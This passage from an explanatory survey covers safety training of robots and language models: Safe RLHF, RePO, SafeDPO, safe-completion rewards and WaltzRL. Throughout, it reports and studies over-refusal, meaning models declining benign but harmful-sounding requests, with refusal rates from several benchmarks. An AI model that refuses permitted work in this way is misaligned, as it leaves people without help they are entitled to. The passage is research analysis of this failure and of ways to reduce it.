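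An active fallback can fail, and someone has to build it first. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. *SEVI* (2026) advises against learning recovery on the physical robot, because the robot would have to practise close to failure and could be damaged.

Stopping can still be the first choice where it is safe. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no acceptable action tries to brake, back up to an earlier safe position, or find a new plan, in that order, before asking a human to take over. Braking counts as always available only if the designer has verified it in advance for every state in which the robot will operate. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot could avoid every collision by always stopping.

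## Refusal as inaction: language models trained under a harm limit

A language model can meet a limit on harm by refusing every request, just as a robot can often meet a cost limit by not moving. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model under such a limit, and it became much safer without refusing everything. Later tests found that this method adds few refusals of harmless questions, while a stricter method that rules out every unsafe answer adds more.

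### Helpfulness as reward and harm as cost

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In CMDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

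A single ranking of two answers mixes judgments of helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. The annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

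The reward model $R(x,y)$ scores the helpfulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A separate cost model $C(x,y)$ learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels, so that unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones below. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. The researchers considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(x,y)\bigr] \le b.$$

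The limit $b$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. As with Minitaur, the algorithm divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ and adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - b\bigr).$$

The multiplier falls while the model is within its limit, but it falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

### How a refusal differs from a motionless robot

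A plain refusal normally has a negative cost, so a model that refuses everything satisfies a limit of zero with slack. For their theory in *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that every prompt has a safe answer, and they call this assumption mild because a refusal is always available.

Refusing differs from a robot staying still, though, because a refusal is text that gets its own reward and cost, whereas zero torque always has the lowest possible cost. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests an alternative can score well for helpfulness. A refusal can also do harm. When the researchers asked their first model about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer but then described suitable weapons.

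Some requests should be refused. The failure that corresponds to collapse is *over-refusal*, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as refusing a benign query that sounds harmful.

Safe RLHF discourages blanket refusal by penalizing the KL divergence from the starting model and by continuing to train on ordinary examples of instructions and answers. If the starting model refuses one harmless question in a thousand, a model that refuses all of them has a divergence of at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ per question.

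But a limit on average cost can also train the model to refuse harmless questions, because the objective $R - \lambda C$ rewards lower cost even when an answer is already safe. Suppose that a direct answer to a harmless question has a reward of 4 and a cost of −2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −8. The answer scores $4 + 2\lambda$ and the refusal scores $1 + 8\lambda$, so refusing scores higher whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

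### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that answered harmful and harmless requests alike. They trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third, they looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data.

According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also compared models in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer it to Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

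The multiplier started at 1 in the first round. Dai and colleagues report that it shrank when the model met the limit, which kept training from reducing helpfulness to gain harmlessness. By the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness while reward rose. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights. Weights of 5 or more and weights of 0.5 or less each improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

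These results don't show whether excessive refusals rose, because the paper gives no refusal rate and its evaluation didn't separately test harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Some of the gain in helpfulness may even have come from better refusals. In the murder-weapon example, the final model refused and suggested contacting the police or a crisis centre.

In a later human evaluation by Kim and colleagues, five annotators rated answers to 100 questions from the same family of data. Their version of Safe RLHF scored 0.932 for safety and 0.497 for helpfulness, while the model it started from scored 0.43 and 0.868. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement between these helpfulness ratings and automatic scores to different definitions of helpfulness. The lower helpfulness score isn't evidence of excessive refusal, because a model that stops answering harmful questions should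 become less helpful to the people who ask them.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In a published Safe RLHF model that Peng and colleagues tested, safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average cost. The average was −12.5, far below the limit of 0, even though the cost model rated 9% of the answers as unsafe.

Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the harm in unsafe answers. For each batch, it does the following:

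1. It scores every answer and separates those with a cost above zero from the rest.
2. For the safe answers, it maximises reward and ignores cost.
3. For the unsafe answers, it maximises $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$.
4. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch average of $\max(C, 0)$, up to a fixed ceiling.

The weight $\lambda$ can never fall, like a multiplier under a limit of zero in Safety Gymnasium. In RePO, though, it has no direct effect on answers that the cost model scores as safe. In the example with costs of −2 and −8, both responses would count as safe, so the direct answer would be preferred because its reward is higher. If the cost model scores a harmless answer as harmful, however, RePO also pushes the language model towards refusal.

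Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model. The last column gives the change in the reward model's average score.

| Model and training | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Average cost | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 44% | 24% | 6.2 | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% | −12.5 | −0.71 |
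| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96% | 72% | −13.9 | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 42% | 22% | 7.5 | |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% | −6.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | 91% | 69% | −12.4 | +0.16 |

RePO was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF in both cases. The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because the same model guided the training. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts and found many more unsafe answers, but it ranked the two methods in the same order.

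In the Llama comparison, the researchers did not let Safe RLHF's multiplier fall below 1, so training kept rewarding lower cost long after the average cost had met the limit. This probably explains why the average ended so far below zero, and it may explain some of the lost helpfulness. Safe RLHF might have done better if the multiplier could have fallen further.

Peng and colleagues' tests used unsafe and controversial prompts, so they don't show whether RePO reduces refusals of harmless questions.

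*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average instead of applying it to each answer. It warns that enforcing safety on every sample would make optimisation brittle, because it would depend on the worst violation. The method applies a fixed penalty only when the average is over the limit, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. RePO partly avoids the brittleness by averaging the violations instead of penalising only the largest.

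*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

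### Whether a harm limit causes refusals

To show that a limit causes refusals, researchers have to compare models that differ only in the limit. Kim and colleagues came close by training several of their models from the same version of Alpaca-7B on the same data. They then tested these models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

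| Training | Refusals of safe prompts | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF, average limit | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO, limit on every answer | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on ranked pairs of answers, without a reward model. If people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the ranking. If both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair. It also trains the model to have a wider gap between the probabilities of safe and unsafe answers.

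The model trained only for helpfulness used ordinary DPO, so these changes are essentially the only difference between it and SafeDPO. They raised the number of refused safe prompts from 0 to 31 out of 250, which is good evidence that the safety requirement caused the refusals. Safe RLHF refused only 8, but it uses a different training algorithm, so the form of the limit may not explain the whole difference. The model trained only for harmlessness refused 10 safe prompts without any limit.

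The theory behind SafeDPO suggests that these refusals are a failure of learning. Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy under a limit on every answer is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } C(x,y) \le 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. If every plausible answer to a harmless question is safe, the limit excludes nothing, and the best policy for that question is the same as without the limit. A perfectly trained model would therefore refuse it no more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that the real model is cautious when a harmless prompt uses the same words as harmful ones.

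*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models were more likely to reject harmless queries that were closer in meaning to cues from their safety training. Adding harmless training examples with similar cues substantially reduced these refusals while keeping a strong defence against attacks. The effect appeared across several safety-training methods and model families.

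Safety training can also cause refusals that have little to do with sensitive wording. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models trained with a method called Deep Alignment refused substantially more often than their base models on harmless tests, including mathematics and programming. Their refusal rates often reached double-digit percentages.

### Refusal rates in deployed models

Excessive refusal became well known in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes models that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because of the word "kill", and says such refusals have since become less prominent. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of prompts that seem harmful but are not, found fewer refusals in newer models. It also found that models that refused toxic prompts more often tended to refuse safe ones more often.

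The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. *FalseReject* (2025) gave eight models the same five tests, and the models' average refusal rate ranged from 6.2% on OR-Bench to 40.65% on the paper's own test. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 17.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 84.3% of those in FalseReject.

Refusals can also come from software outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the hard version of OR-Bench. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not remove that share.

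Automatic counts of refusals add further errors. In the same paper, counting standard refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the full answers put it at 20.9%. The phrase count was higher because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase count was too low, at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because the model refused in a more conversational style.

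Refusal rates can still be very high on specialised topics. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign prompts 91.7% of the time, although there were only 12 of them, each tried five times. On the full set, which also included more sensitive prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused none and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. One change to the prompts' framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

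These figures show that some models refuse too much, but not that a harm limit is the cause. The models differ in their data, training and filters, and none of these tests compares a model with an otherwise identical one trained without a harm limit.

### Training models to give safe, useful answers

Researchers can discourage excessive refusal by giving it a low score. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used neither a cost limit nor a multiplier. They gave each answer a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and rewarded their product:

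$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't helpful. A refusal gets a higher helpfulness score if it gives clear reasons and offers a safe alternative.

Suppose the answer to a chemistry question could help with either research or building a weapon. A detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ scores 0.45, a general explanation with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.6, and a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.1. The general explanation scores highest, but if it weren't available, the partly unsafe answer would score higher than the refusal, so the product isn't a strict limit on harm.

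OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

The second model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. On these prompts, the second model offered cautions and alternatives instead of just refusing. The gain was small for benign prompts, where excessive refusal would matter most. In a separate comparison, human reviewers found the second model's answers more helpful in 53% of cases and the first model's in 30%. The second model scored 0.90 for safety and the first scored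 0.87.

The model therefore changed most in how it refused malicious requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in the same direction, from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, penalised excessive refusal more directly. Their method, WaltzRL, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise, so a model that refused everything would get no reward on harmless prompts. A second model reads each draft and, if it finds either fault, suggests how to revise it. The second model gets a reward when its suggestions improve the answer.

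Compared with the original model, WaltzRL reduced excessive refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9% and unsafe answers to a set of adversarial prompts from 39.0% to 4.6%. Safety filters also made answers safer but increased excessive refusals. When the researchers replaced the content of the advice with a standard sentence based on the correct verdict, the results were worse than with WaltzRL, especially when the first model had to turn a refusal into a helpful answer.

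Refusal can also be constrained directly. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires the probability of refusal to be high for unsafe prompts and low for every safe prompt, while training maximises helpfulness. A model that refuses everything violates the second requirement, just as the immobile video-game character violated its success constraint. The limits apply only to prompts in the training data, so a model might violate them on other prompts. The constraints did not generalise well in early experiments with about 30,000 examples, so the researchers built their training set from a collection of 330,000.
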